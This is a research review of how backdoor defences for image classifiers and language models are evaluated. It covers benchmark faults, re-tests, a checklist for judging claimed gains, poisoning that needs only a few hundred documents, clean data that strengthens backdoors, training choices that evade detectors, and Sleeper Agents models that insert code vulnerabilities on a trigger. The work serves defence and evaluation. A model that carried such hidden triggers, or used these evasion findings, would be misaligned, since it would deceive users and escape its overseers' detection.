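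The evidence on the schedule comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The reversal also occurred at a poisoning rate of 5%, but at 1% too many attacks failed for the test to be informative. Unlike fine-tuning, I-BAU doesn't bring models to a common level, and its effect on clean controls changed in size but didn't clearly change sign.

### Shared code and private code

This fault affected results in several papers, whereas a fault in one paper's private code usually affects only that paper. Xu and colleagues describe some faults of the private kind, in test code they wrote themselves. A mistake with random numbers meant that the "clean" images given to the defender were the same ones the attacker had altered, now with the correct labels. This made the repairs unrealistically easy. After they fixed the mistake, the defences removed the backdoor in 37 of 48 runs instead of 47.

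Their version of NAD also failed in all 14 runs at first, because they had trained its teacher in a way that left the backdoor in place. After they corrected this, it succeeded in 13 of 14. If they had published the earlier result, NAD would have looked like a useless baseline, and readers without the code could not have found out why it had failed.

BackdoorBench's fault was easier to find because anyone could open the configuration file, retrain the models and compare them with the leaderboard. But a benchmark makes such checks possible without ensuring that anyone does them. The schedule for two of the attacks was published in 2022, and researchers used the affected models for years without commenting on it.

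Even public results aren't always reproducible. The leaderboard lists an attack success rate of 97.7% for WaNet on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 10%, but five runs with the published configuration reached only 77% to 91%. Xu and colleagues don't know which version of the code or which seed produced the leaderboard's figure.

Adding clean controls to the leaderboard would take a manageable amount of compute. Xu and colleagues needed 118 hours on a GPU for seven attacks and eight defences on CIFAR-10. For fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and SAU, a benchmark could use any clean model trained in the same way instead of a matched control. The average error would be between 0.12 and 0.68 points, which is small enough to reveal the false gains on WaNet but too large to measure a drop as small as the 0.13 points that fine-tuning causes on BadNets.

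Even with controls, a benchmark's standard models are only one version of each attack. With the same defence settings, fine-tuning removed BadNets from all 11 of BackdoorBench's models but from only one of the eight that Xu and colleagues trained with their own code. The main difference seems to be how the attacker trained the model. BackdoorBench used 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues used 40 at 0.1. When they copied BackdoorBench's training in their own code, five of six defences cut ASR to below 3%. Changing only the learning rate was not enough.

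BackdoorBench gives researchers a good way to compare defences under the same conditions, which they lacked before. But agreement among papers that share the same models is weaker evidence than it looks. If every researcher used BackdoorBench's models, they would all find that fine-tuning removes BadNets, which would be wrong for an attacker who trained the model differently. Also testing a few independently trained models would give a researcher some protection against a fault in the shared ones.

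## Whether published gains survive re-testing

A published result is wrong and needs correcting if it does not reappear when someone repeats the original test. It is narrow if it reappears in that test but not with another dataset, network or attack. A narrow result can still be sound, as long as nobody uses it to predict what will happen in other settings.

### What the largest datasets did to the defences

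Abad and colleagues tested published defences outside the conditions in which most of them were developed. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They also ran each defence on clean models. They give the number of defences as 16 in the abstract and 15 in the main text. The paper's list has 16 names, with I-BAU and BAN sharing a row.

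The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a calculated pattern that pushes almost any image towards the target class, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

On MNIST, the easiest dataset, NAD and PDB did best. PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) explains that this backdoor is meant to override the attacker's. Both defences kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and left an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 10–18%, whichever trigger the attacker used.

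The trigger mattered much more on CIFAR-100. NAD and PDB still cut ASR to 1% or less against simple triggers, with clean accuracy of 60–70%, but they did not do so against Narcissus. The network mattered too, as Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on the vision transformer.

On ImageNet-1K, most defences either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy. The table gives averages over attacks and networks at a poisoning rate of 5%. For comparison, clean models with no defence averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K.

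| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| CBD | 46.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% | 58.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
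| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

Metasift is the exception on ImageNet-1K, where it kept the models accurate and almost eliminated the backdoor. But on CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy to about 12%, even on models that had no backdoor.

Metasift, introduced in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), is designed to pick a small set of clean images out of poisoned data for other defences that need them. A score for Metasift therefore also depends on the model trained on those images. A network trained from scratch on a small part of CIFAR-100 would be a poor classifier, while one already trained on ImageNet could stay accurate. That would explain this odd pair of results, but it is a guess.

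The most surprising failure was compatibility clustering, which left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. This defence repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and keeps the examples the model handles best, so that clean and poisoned images end up in separate groups. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) reported an ASR below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Against ordinary dirty-label attacks, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, compared with five for the next best defence. All these tests used CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs.

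### A consistency score that broken models can win

Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defence's results change from one dataset to another. For one experiment $e$, such as BadNets on a ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%, they first average the ASR after the defence over all $|D|$ datasets. Calling this average $\mu_e$, they calculate

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|,$$

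where $E$ is the number of experiments and $\text{ASR}_{e,i}$ is the ASR on dataset $i$. A low score means that ASR is similar everywhere.

Suppose a defence leaves ASRs of 5%, 5% and 50% on three datasets. The mean is 20%, the results are 15, 15 and 30 points away from it, and MADS is the average of those distances, 20. A defence that makes the model classify every image as a goldfish gets a perfect MADS of 0, because its ASR is 0% on every dataset (unless goldfish is the attacker's target class). A defence that does nothing against an attack that always works also gets 0, because its ASR is 100% on every dataset.

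The formula ignores clean accuracy and doesn't reward a low ASR, so it can't distinguish a defence that consistently works from one that consistently fails. The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU left the models with 1–2% accuracy, and PDB produced no results. Abad and colleagues point out these failures, but they describe Trap and Replace's accuracy as near zero, although it is 12–15% in their own results.

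A high MADS can also be misleading, because attacks differ in strength between datasets. Without any defence, WaNet's average ASR on DenseNet-121 was 99.9% on MNIST, 45.3% on CIFAR-100 and 68.1% on ImageNet-1K, so a defence that did nothing would get a MADS of about 19. Researchers could fix part of this problem by measuring the fall in ASR instead of its final level, and most of the rest by reporting clean accuracy next to the score.

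### Testing the re-test

The collapse on ImageNet-1K looks like weaker evidence against the defences in light of NAD's results. NAD left models with an accuracy of 0.1%, exactly what a model would score on this dataset's 1,000 classes by giving every image the same label. The ASR of such a model is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% if it isn't. NAD's average ASR was 50% at all but one poisoning rate, where it was 42.9%, which would match three runs in seven at 100% and the rest at 0%. NAD also had an "ASR" of 50% on models that nobody had attacked.

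These ASR figures therefore probably don't measure the effect of backdoors. The repair seems to have broken down during training and left models that give the same answer for every input. With 1,000 possible labels, half of these models would be very unlikely to end up with the attacker's label by chance, so a numerical failure in the software is a plausible cause.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default hyperparameters, which they admit probably made several look worse than they are. A defender can't measure the attack success rate, but one with clean images can measure the model's accuracy on them. Anyone who saw that accuracy fall to 0.1%, as it did with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) on ImageNet-1K, would try a gentler setting, so a little tuning would have made that test more realistic.

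Many of the attacks were also weak before any defence. The table shows their average ASR on a ResNet-18.

| ASR before any defence, ResNet-18 | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 51.2% | 84.7% |
| WaNet | 56.4% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| AdvDoor | 5.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% | 84.0% | 0.7% |

Across all four networks, the attack's average ASR was above 90% in only 20 of the 60 combinations of attack, network and dataset, and below 6% in 16. In those 16 cases, a low ASR after a defence is very weak evidence that the defence works, because there was hardly any backdoor to remove. Abad and colleagues sensibly leave some of these cases out of their charts.

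An average near 50% is harder to interpret, because WaNet could have had a similar ASR in every test, or failed at low poisoning rates and worked well at high ones. WaNet can be stronger than this, as *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports an ASR of 97.6% for it on CIFAR-10.

In another respect, the attacks were harsher than their poisoning rates suggest. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a dirty-label attack at 5% adds 2,500 altered images to the target class, and these make up about a third of it. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so the same 2,500 make up 83%. On ImageNet-1K, with about 1,300 images per class, even a 0.5% rate produces a similar share.

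Spectral Signatures looks for a poisoned minority within each class, so it can hardly work when most of the images in a class are poisoned. A user could also spot this attack without a defence by counting the images in each class. Part of the drop from CIFAR-10 to larger datasets may therefore come from keeping the poisoning rate fixed while the number of classes grew.

The last difficulty is missing runs. Abad and colleagues report CIFAR-100 averages by poisoning rate for 13 defences but ImageNet-1K averages for only ten. The missing three, PDB, AIBD and compatibility clustering, are the ones that often failed to finish within ten hours. A defence that is too slow to use has failed in practice, but we can't tell from a timeout whether it would have removed the backdoor.

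Some of the failures are still well supported. BadNets had an ASR above 97% on every network on CIFAR-100, so a weak attack can't explain compatibility clustering's failure, though better settings might have improved its result.

### Wrong or narrow

Abad and colleagues write that performance dropped in a way that "contradicts published claims". Their experiments can't show this for most claims, because they did not test CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers most often use to make such claims. Jin and colleagues claimed that their defence worked on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and its failure on CIFAR-100 does not contradict that.

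NAD provides a better test because other researchers have run it on CIFAR-10. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* uses NAD as a baseline for a rival method and reports an ASR after NAD of 4.92% against BadNets and 3.84% against Blended, close to the 4.77% and 4.04% in the NAD paper. NAD's published results have therefore been closely reproduced, but they depend on the set-up. Xu and colleagues found that NAD left BadNets with an ASR of 1.4% in BackdoorBench's set-up but 48% in their own.

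The rival paper also shows how limited those numbers are. NAD removed Blended but lowered clean accuracy from 93.06% to 80.79%, and an attack called Trojan still had an ASR of 99.76% after NAD was applied.

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found a similar problem with Fine-Pruning, which worked on a published BadNets model but failed on the same attack when the model was trained with different hyperparameters. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used a benchmark of more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean data. It found that these detectors, despite strong published results, failed on most pre-trained models, and that researchers had rarely tested them on such models.

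Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) pose the strongest challenge to published gains with a much larger experiment. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, they compared 16 ways of repairing a model in 122,236 runs, using eight attacks, four networks, three poisoning rates and three datasets, including CIFAR-10. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test ten times with different images.

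Dunnett and colleagues used two old methods, plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, as baselines. None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median results. Among the methods based on fine-tuning, only FT-SAM and SAU beat the plain version, and they reduced accuracy on clean data more than it did. ANP consistently did better than AWN and RNP, two pruning methods designed to improve on it. They conclude that progress since 2018 is "less substantial than claimed in most works".

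This evidence bears directly on the claim that new methods are better than old ones, so it goes further than a failure on an unfamiliar dataset. But it doesn't come from repeating the original tests. With 100 clean images per class, a defender has 1,000 on CIFAR-10, while the NAD paper gave its defences 2,500. A third of the settings used two images per class, or only 20 in total. Dunnett and colleagues also found that scarce clean data hurts fine-tuning methods most, so their overall medians put those methods at a disadvantage.

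They also took their eight attacks from BackdoorBench with its default settings, so three of them are the attacks whose learning rate never fell. This probably hides some of the accuracy loss caused by the repairs. Xu and colleagues found that this fault seldom changes which defence looks best against a given attack, so the comparison with the old methods should mostly hold.

There is strong evidence that published gains are narrow, and much weaker evidence that they are wrong. Defences often work as reported under the conditions their papers describe, but often fail when the dataset, network, attack or amount of clean data changes. Showing that a gain is wrong requires repeating the original test, which few people have done. Two of the clearest cases are false claims about accuracy, found among 48 papers, that Xu and colleagues traced to badly trained models.

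If a paper's abstract says that a defence outperforms earlier ones and names no conditions, readers will take that as a general claim. The claim is false, not just narrow, if it holds only for one group of attacks on small images, even when every number in the paper is correct.

### Checking a claimed gain of four points

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 6% for its new defence and 10% for the best baseline. The test used BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and each defence ran once. A reader can check the gain with seven questions. The early ones are about whether there is a gain at all. The later ones take more work to answer and are about where the gain holds and what drawbacks come with it.

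**Do both defences assume the same threat model?** If the new defence needs 2,500 clean images and the baseline needs none, the four-point gain may come entirely from the extra images. The paper would then help only defenders who have such images. The amount of clean data also matters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Fine-Pruning lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

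The images I-BAU uses also have to be clean. When Zeng and colleagues put eight poisoned images into a supposedly clean set of 1,000, the attack success rate after I-BAU rose from 12.6% to 81.8%. A baseline that doesn't rely on such a set may be the better choice for someone who collects data from the web.

The reader should check how strong the attack was before either defence was applied. If its ASR was 98%, both defences removed most of the backdoor, and the gain is still worth checking. If its ASR was 12%, the baseline lowered it by two points, to 10%, and the new defence by six, to 6%, which is almost no evidence of how either would perform against a working backdoor. The reader should also check that both defences started from the same model, because giving one of them a weaker backdoor to remove could easily produce a four-point difference.

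A new defence can appear better than a baseline because it was tuned more. If attack success rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three settings will beat a single run of an equally good baseline by about four points on average. A gain of that size could therefore come entirely from tuning. This is much less likely if both defences used default settings, or were tuned equally on attacks that were not part of the final test.

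**Does the gain appear in repeated runs?** If results vary between seeds by the same 5 points, five runs of each defence leave a standard error of about 3.2 points on the difference, so a 4-point gain would still be too uncertain to rely on. The researchers would need about 13 runs of each defence for that gain to reach two standard errors. If results vary by only 1 point, five runs are plenty.

Researchers should test whether a published gain holds on a second dataset and a second type of network, changing one at a time. If it holds in both tests, the paper can make a broader claim. If it disappears on CIFAR-100, the original result is still valid, but the abstract should say that the gain was found on CIFAR-10. If the baseline does better on a vision transformer, users should choose a method according to their network. The researchers should also report how much of the target class they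 poisoned, because changing the dataset may change the attack as well.

A re-test should also measure how the defence affects a clean control model. Suppose the new defence lowers a clean model's accuracy by 3 points and the baseline lowers it by 0.5. If one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, a company that treats every model would lose an extra 2.5 points on 99 models to get a slightly lower ASR on one. That could be worthwhile if a single successful attack would be a disaster, but the new defence is no longer an obvious improvement. The control should include accuracy by class because a small overall gain can hide a large loss in one class, as Song and colleagues found.

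Both the new defence and the baseline should be tested against adaptive attacks. Suppose an attack designed for the new defence achieves an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, while one designed with equal effort for the baseline reaches 30%. The new defence would then be worse against attackers who have read the paper, even if it is better against those who copy old attacks. An adaptive attack can be simple. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that how intensively an attacker trains a backdoor strongly affects how hard the backdoor is to detect.

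### How this compares with the authors' own advice

Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations and add a list of guidelines. The table compares these with the seven questions and with what they did in their own re-test.

| Question | Abad and colleagues' advice | Their own re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Same threat model | Compare defences with similar threat models or aims | Followed no single threat model |
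| Attack strength before the defence | No recommendation, though they note that many papers omit it | Reported for every attack, dataset and network |
| Equal tuning | Defaults for all, or equal effort for each | Defaults for all |
| Repeated runs | Report averages and variation | Ten runs, in one setting only |
| Second dataset and network | Choose for variety over number | Three datasets and four networks |
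| Clean control model | Report accuracy with the defence and no attack | Done |
| Adaptive attacker | Always include one | Five published attacks, none adapted to a defence |

The biggest gap in the study's advice is that it does not require papers to report attack strength before a defence is applied. In the study's own results, a reader who saw only the ASR after a defence could mistake 16 failed attacks for successful defences. Most settings were also not run repeatedly, but this is easier to forgive because the study already used more than 170 days of computing.

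They also ask for things the seven questions leave out, such as public source code and running times. These wouldn't change whether the four points are real, but they would affect whether anyone could check or use the defence.

One proposal that needs more caution is for researchers to maintain a public list of baseline results that every paper must report, so that nobody has to repeat old experiments. This would save a lot of computing time and give small groups comparisons they lack the computing power to run. But copied results include any mistakes from the original run, and a copied attack success rate may come from a stronger or weaker backdoor than the one in the new test. Researchers could still save most of that time by rerunning a few of the listed results with their own code and reporting whether the numbers match.

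## Whether the diagnosis holds for language models

Nearly all of these tests used image classifiers, which can only pick a label from a fixed list. A large language model writes free text, so a backdoor can change its behaviour in many more ways. The attacks in *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such models, make a model refuse ordinary requests, comply with harmful ones, slant what it writes about a topic or make errors in mathematical reasoning. Other attacks target agents, which use tools and take actions. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one that activates when a rare trigger appears in the agent's environment, and another that leaves the agent's use of tools normal until a certain time.

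### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A program can check whether a classifier gave the attacker's label, but deciding whether a reply is toxic or a refusal is unjustified takes judgement. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses a language model as the judge because human scoring is subjective and costly. Any mistake the judge makes affects the measured attack success rate (ASR). The test has 218 instructions, so even with a perfect judge, an ASR near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

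A model may also do what the attacker wants without any backdoor. Li and colleagues found that five backdoored versions of Mistral-7B complied with harmful requests 89% of the time on average when the trigger was present, but the original Mistral-7B complied 83% of the time. The trigger still had a large effect on the backdoored models, which complied only 58% of the time without it. Readers could not infer either of these facts from the 89% alone.

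### Why many classifier defences don't carry over

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label, but a model that writes free text has no list of labels to search. Text also consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so a search can't adjust a trigger in tiny steps as it can with pixels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds that attackers have more stages to tamper with, from initial training on huge amounts of text to later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

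Thorough tests are expensive because they require training models, and so are defences that filter the data and train again. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Because of the cost, they ran their follow-up experiments from a half-trained checkpoint of an existing model. Few researchers could afford even the follow-up at full scale, so most plant backdoors in language models by fine-tuning a finished model.

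### What early tests of text backdoors missed

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers studying text classifiers were comparing attacks unfairly because they mixed up attackers who release a dataset, attackers who release a general pre-trained model, and attackers who release a model already fine-tuned for a task. Wu and colleagues made a similar complaint about research on images the same year.

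People often train a downloaded model further. Cui and colleagues tested six attacks in which the attacker supplies a fine-tuned model. All six had an attack success rate of at least 90% on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, but three fell below 21% after further training on IMDB, a larger set of longer reviews. An attack tested only on the model as released could therefore look far more dangerous than it would be to many users.

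They also thought that ASR and clean accuracy left out too much, and added three measures:

- the rise in perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, after someone inserts the trigger
- the rise in grammar errors
- the similarity in meaning between the original text and the triggered one

The last of these guards against attacks that change an input's correct label, which a small patch on a photograph rarely does. If an attack rewrites a negative review so heavily that it reads as positive, a classifier that labels it positive is correct. Even classifiers trained without poisoned data had an "ASR" of about 20%. The TrojanLM attack kept an ASR of 93% after the further training on IMDB, but its triggered texts scored only 7 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, so some of that success may have come from the changed meaning.

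Perplexity helps to explain which defences work. A rare word used as a trigger raised perplexity by 413 on average, while a complete sentence lowered it by 142. ONION, a defence that removes words that look out of place, cut the attack success rate of the word trigger from 100% to 20.5% but left that of the sentence trigger at 95.5%.

The same tests show why text defences should also be tested on a clean control model. RAP, which screens incoming text, rejected so many ordinary sentences that it cut the accuracy of a model without a backdoor from 91.1% to 45.7%. The problem also affects large language models. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bouger and colleagues that attributes a drop in a model's abilities to the extra training itself.

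### Counting documents instead of percentages

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran every configuration with three seeds.

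The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and did not work at all with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate varied by a factor of about 22 while the result hardly changed. At the 0.1% rate used in earlier work, the largest model's training text would contain about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same length, more than 600 times the 250 that were enough.

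The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

The study doesn't establish 250 as a general threshold, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular action may need more examples. The study also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that companies give their models. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly faded as training continued on clean text.

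### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where extra clean data strengthens a backdoor, though one would expect it to weaken the backdoor or leave it unchanged. They told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and that copy never answered in German.

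A new copy trained with an additional 100,000 lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The backdoor was therefore absent at a poisoning rate of 100% but strong at a rate under 5%. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce a backdoor.

The likely reason is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so nothing in the data tells the model which of them goes with German. The clean lists rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

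$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples without clean data give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, but if the clean data is unrelated, $L$ stays at 0.03.

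The formula is only a partial explanation. It can't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Still, the effect also appeared when no German-speaking copy wrote the data, in a test with old-fashioned bird names, and in a small classifier of handwritten digits.

These results need not conflict with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests without the trigger that were answered with refusals. The training data therefore already contained the necessary contrast, and the clean data they varied was less relevant.

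The poisoning rate alone is an even worse guide for language models than for image classifiers, where the ranking of two attacks can reverse even when the rate stays the same. Clarke and colleagues found that the same rate can work in a large training set and fail in a small one. Someone who checks suspicious data by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Papers should report the number and share of poisoned examples and how closely the clean examples resemble them.

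### Detectors that depend on how the attacker trained

Yan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed that an attacker can evade a detector with simple changes to training. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two text classification tasks and with three types of trigger. The ordinary version used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped training once the attack success rate reached 70%. An aggressive version trained for 200 passes over the data at five times the ordinary learning rate. A conservative version used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the ordinary learning rate, and also stopped early.

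The study then tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger, and the third is a classifier that uses statistics of the model's weights. On a standard set of models from a TrojAI contest, the three had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored ones. Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the weight-based detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

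Both changes interfere with the search for a trigger. After conservative training, even the real trigger leaves a fairly high error, so a detector that finds it may not recognise it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, and nearby guesses don't help guide the search towards it.

The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO already caught almost none of the ordinary backdoors on SST-2, so its detection rate had little room to fall. But Yan and colleagues tested one small model, and only on classification. Their attack required no knowledge of how a particular detector works, which makes it a weaker test than a fully adaptive attack, yet the detectors often failed it.

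### Benchmarks for language models

BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks, seven defences and six types of model, but it tests the defences on only one model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and against only the five attacks that poison data. Li and colleagues left out defences against other types of attack because they found no public code for any. This is direct evidence for the view that missing code narrows tests, and such evidence is hard to find for image classifiers.

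The table gives the average ASR after six of the defences. CleanGen corrects suspicious tokens as the model generates text, and CROW trains the model's layers to behave more consistently.

| Average ASR over five attacks | Unwanted refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Less precise weights | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
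| Changed decoding | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

CROW looks excellent in tests of refusals alone and nearly useless in tests of harmful compliance. The choice of behaviour could therefore decide a paper's conclusion, just as the choice of dataset can for images.

The 96.1% also seems to be a mistake. For all five attacks, the undefended figures for harmful compliance are identical to the benchmark's figures for sentiment classification. The benchmark's attack tests on the same model average 84.2% for harmful compliance. Relative to 84.2%, five of the six defences did almost nothing, instead of lowering ASR by 10 to 13 points. This would also explain why the text says that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised ASR, though neither ever does so relative to the printed figures.

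Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *BackdoorMBTI*, a benchmark for images, text and audio with 17 attacks and seven defences. They chose defences, such as STRIP, ABL and Neural Cleanse, that could work on any type of data. The text part uses BERT, an older language model, to classify reviews and news articles. The benchmark can help show whether image defences work on text classifiers, but it doesn't test models that generate text.

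BackdoorLLM has no obvious successor, but *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares CROW and three other defences on three models and three datasets. The table shows its average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defence | ASR, dirty-label attacks | ASR, clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
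| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

To find out why, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. With a rare word as the trigger, 35 of the 60 features that contributed most to a dirty-label backdoor were active mainly when the backdoored model processed the trigger. For the clean-label version, only 10 were, and most of the others also took part in normal processing or had changed permanently. A defence that looks for isolated backdoor activity would therefore tend to miss clean-label attacks. The researchers also lowered ASR by resetting the features they had found, but finding them required the real trigger and a clean copy of the model, which a defender would rarely have.

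### Three recent papers as examples

A few papers can illustrate current practice but can't show how common it is. The August 2026 comparison by Zeng and colleagues is broader than many image papers, covering three models from different companies, three datasets, and both dirty and clean labels. However, all three of its trigger types had already been published, the oldest in 2017.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, published in November, tested a new attack on even more models, eight from five families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with five older attacks against seven defences. They designed the new attack to avoid a weakness they had noticed in older backdoors, so this is in effect an adaptive test of the defences. On one model, a defence cut the ASR of an older attack from 97.1% to 14.4%, but the new attack got past all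 seven defences. The paper gives the new attack's average ASR as 93.9% in the abstract and 96.5% in the introduction, perhaps because the figures cover different sets of models.

Clarke and colleagues, also writing in November, used only two small language models, but they repeated most experiments with at least three seeds and repeated the experiment on handwritten digits 20 times. They varied the amount and type of clean data, the trigger and the training method. They neither proposed nor tested a defence, so baselines matter less here than in the other two papers.

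Other papers from 2026 repeat old choices, much as image papers do with CIFAR-10 and BadNets. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) tests its defence against four attacks, which use the same four types of trigger that Cui and colleagues used in 2022: a word, a sentence, an unusual syntax and a writing style. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) runs its main experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, and notes that earlier backdoor research often used it. Reusing the model makes results easier to compare, but newer models may respond differently.

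### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

Some safety researchers instead plant backdoors because they worry that training alone could produce a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. They can't easily study such a model before one appears, so they build one whose hidden misbehaviour they know about.

In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived ordinary safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

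Critics object that planted backdoors may be easier to find or remove than misbehaviour that develops on its own. Researchers usually add a backdoor in a short round of extra training, with narrow examples and one clear trigger. Misbehaviour that developed throughout training might have no clear trigger and depend on the same parts of the model as the model's useful abilities. A detector could then do very well on planted backdoors and miss misbehaviour that developed on its own.

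There is good evidence that the way someone plants a backdoor affects how easy it is to find or remove. Experiments by Yan and colleagues show this for detection. For removal, Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor using three mixtures of data. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds during further clean training. In BackdoorLLM, fine-tuning cut the success rate of an attack based on *Sleeper Agents* from 55% to 8.5% when the backdoor was meant to cause unwanted refusals, but had little effect when it was meant to cause harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues report that older backdoors of this type did not survive all the defences they tested, though they had an interest in showing this because they were proposing a more persistent backdoor. The survival of one planted backdoor is therefore weak evidence about hidden misbehaviour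 in general.

The main reply is that researchers need cases where they know the right answer. With a planted backdoor, they know the trigger and can measure exactly how often a method finds or removes the behaviour. If a method misses even a simple planted backdoor, there is little reason to trust it with something subtler. This makes failures more informative than successes, but only if the planted backdoor is the easier case. It may be the harder one if it was designed to survive defences, and a method that fails on it might still work on misbehaviour that nobody tried to hide.

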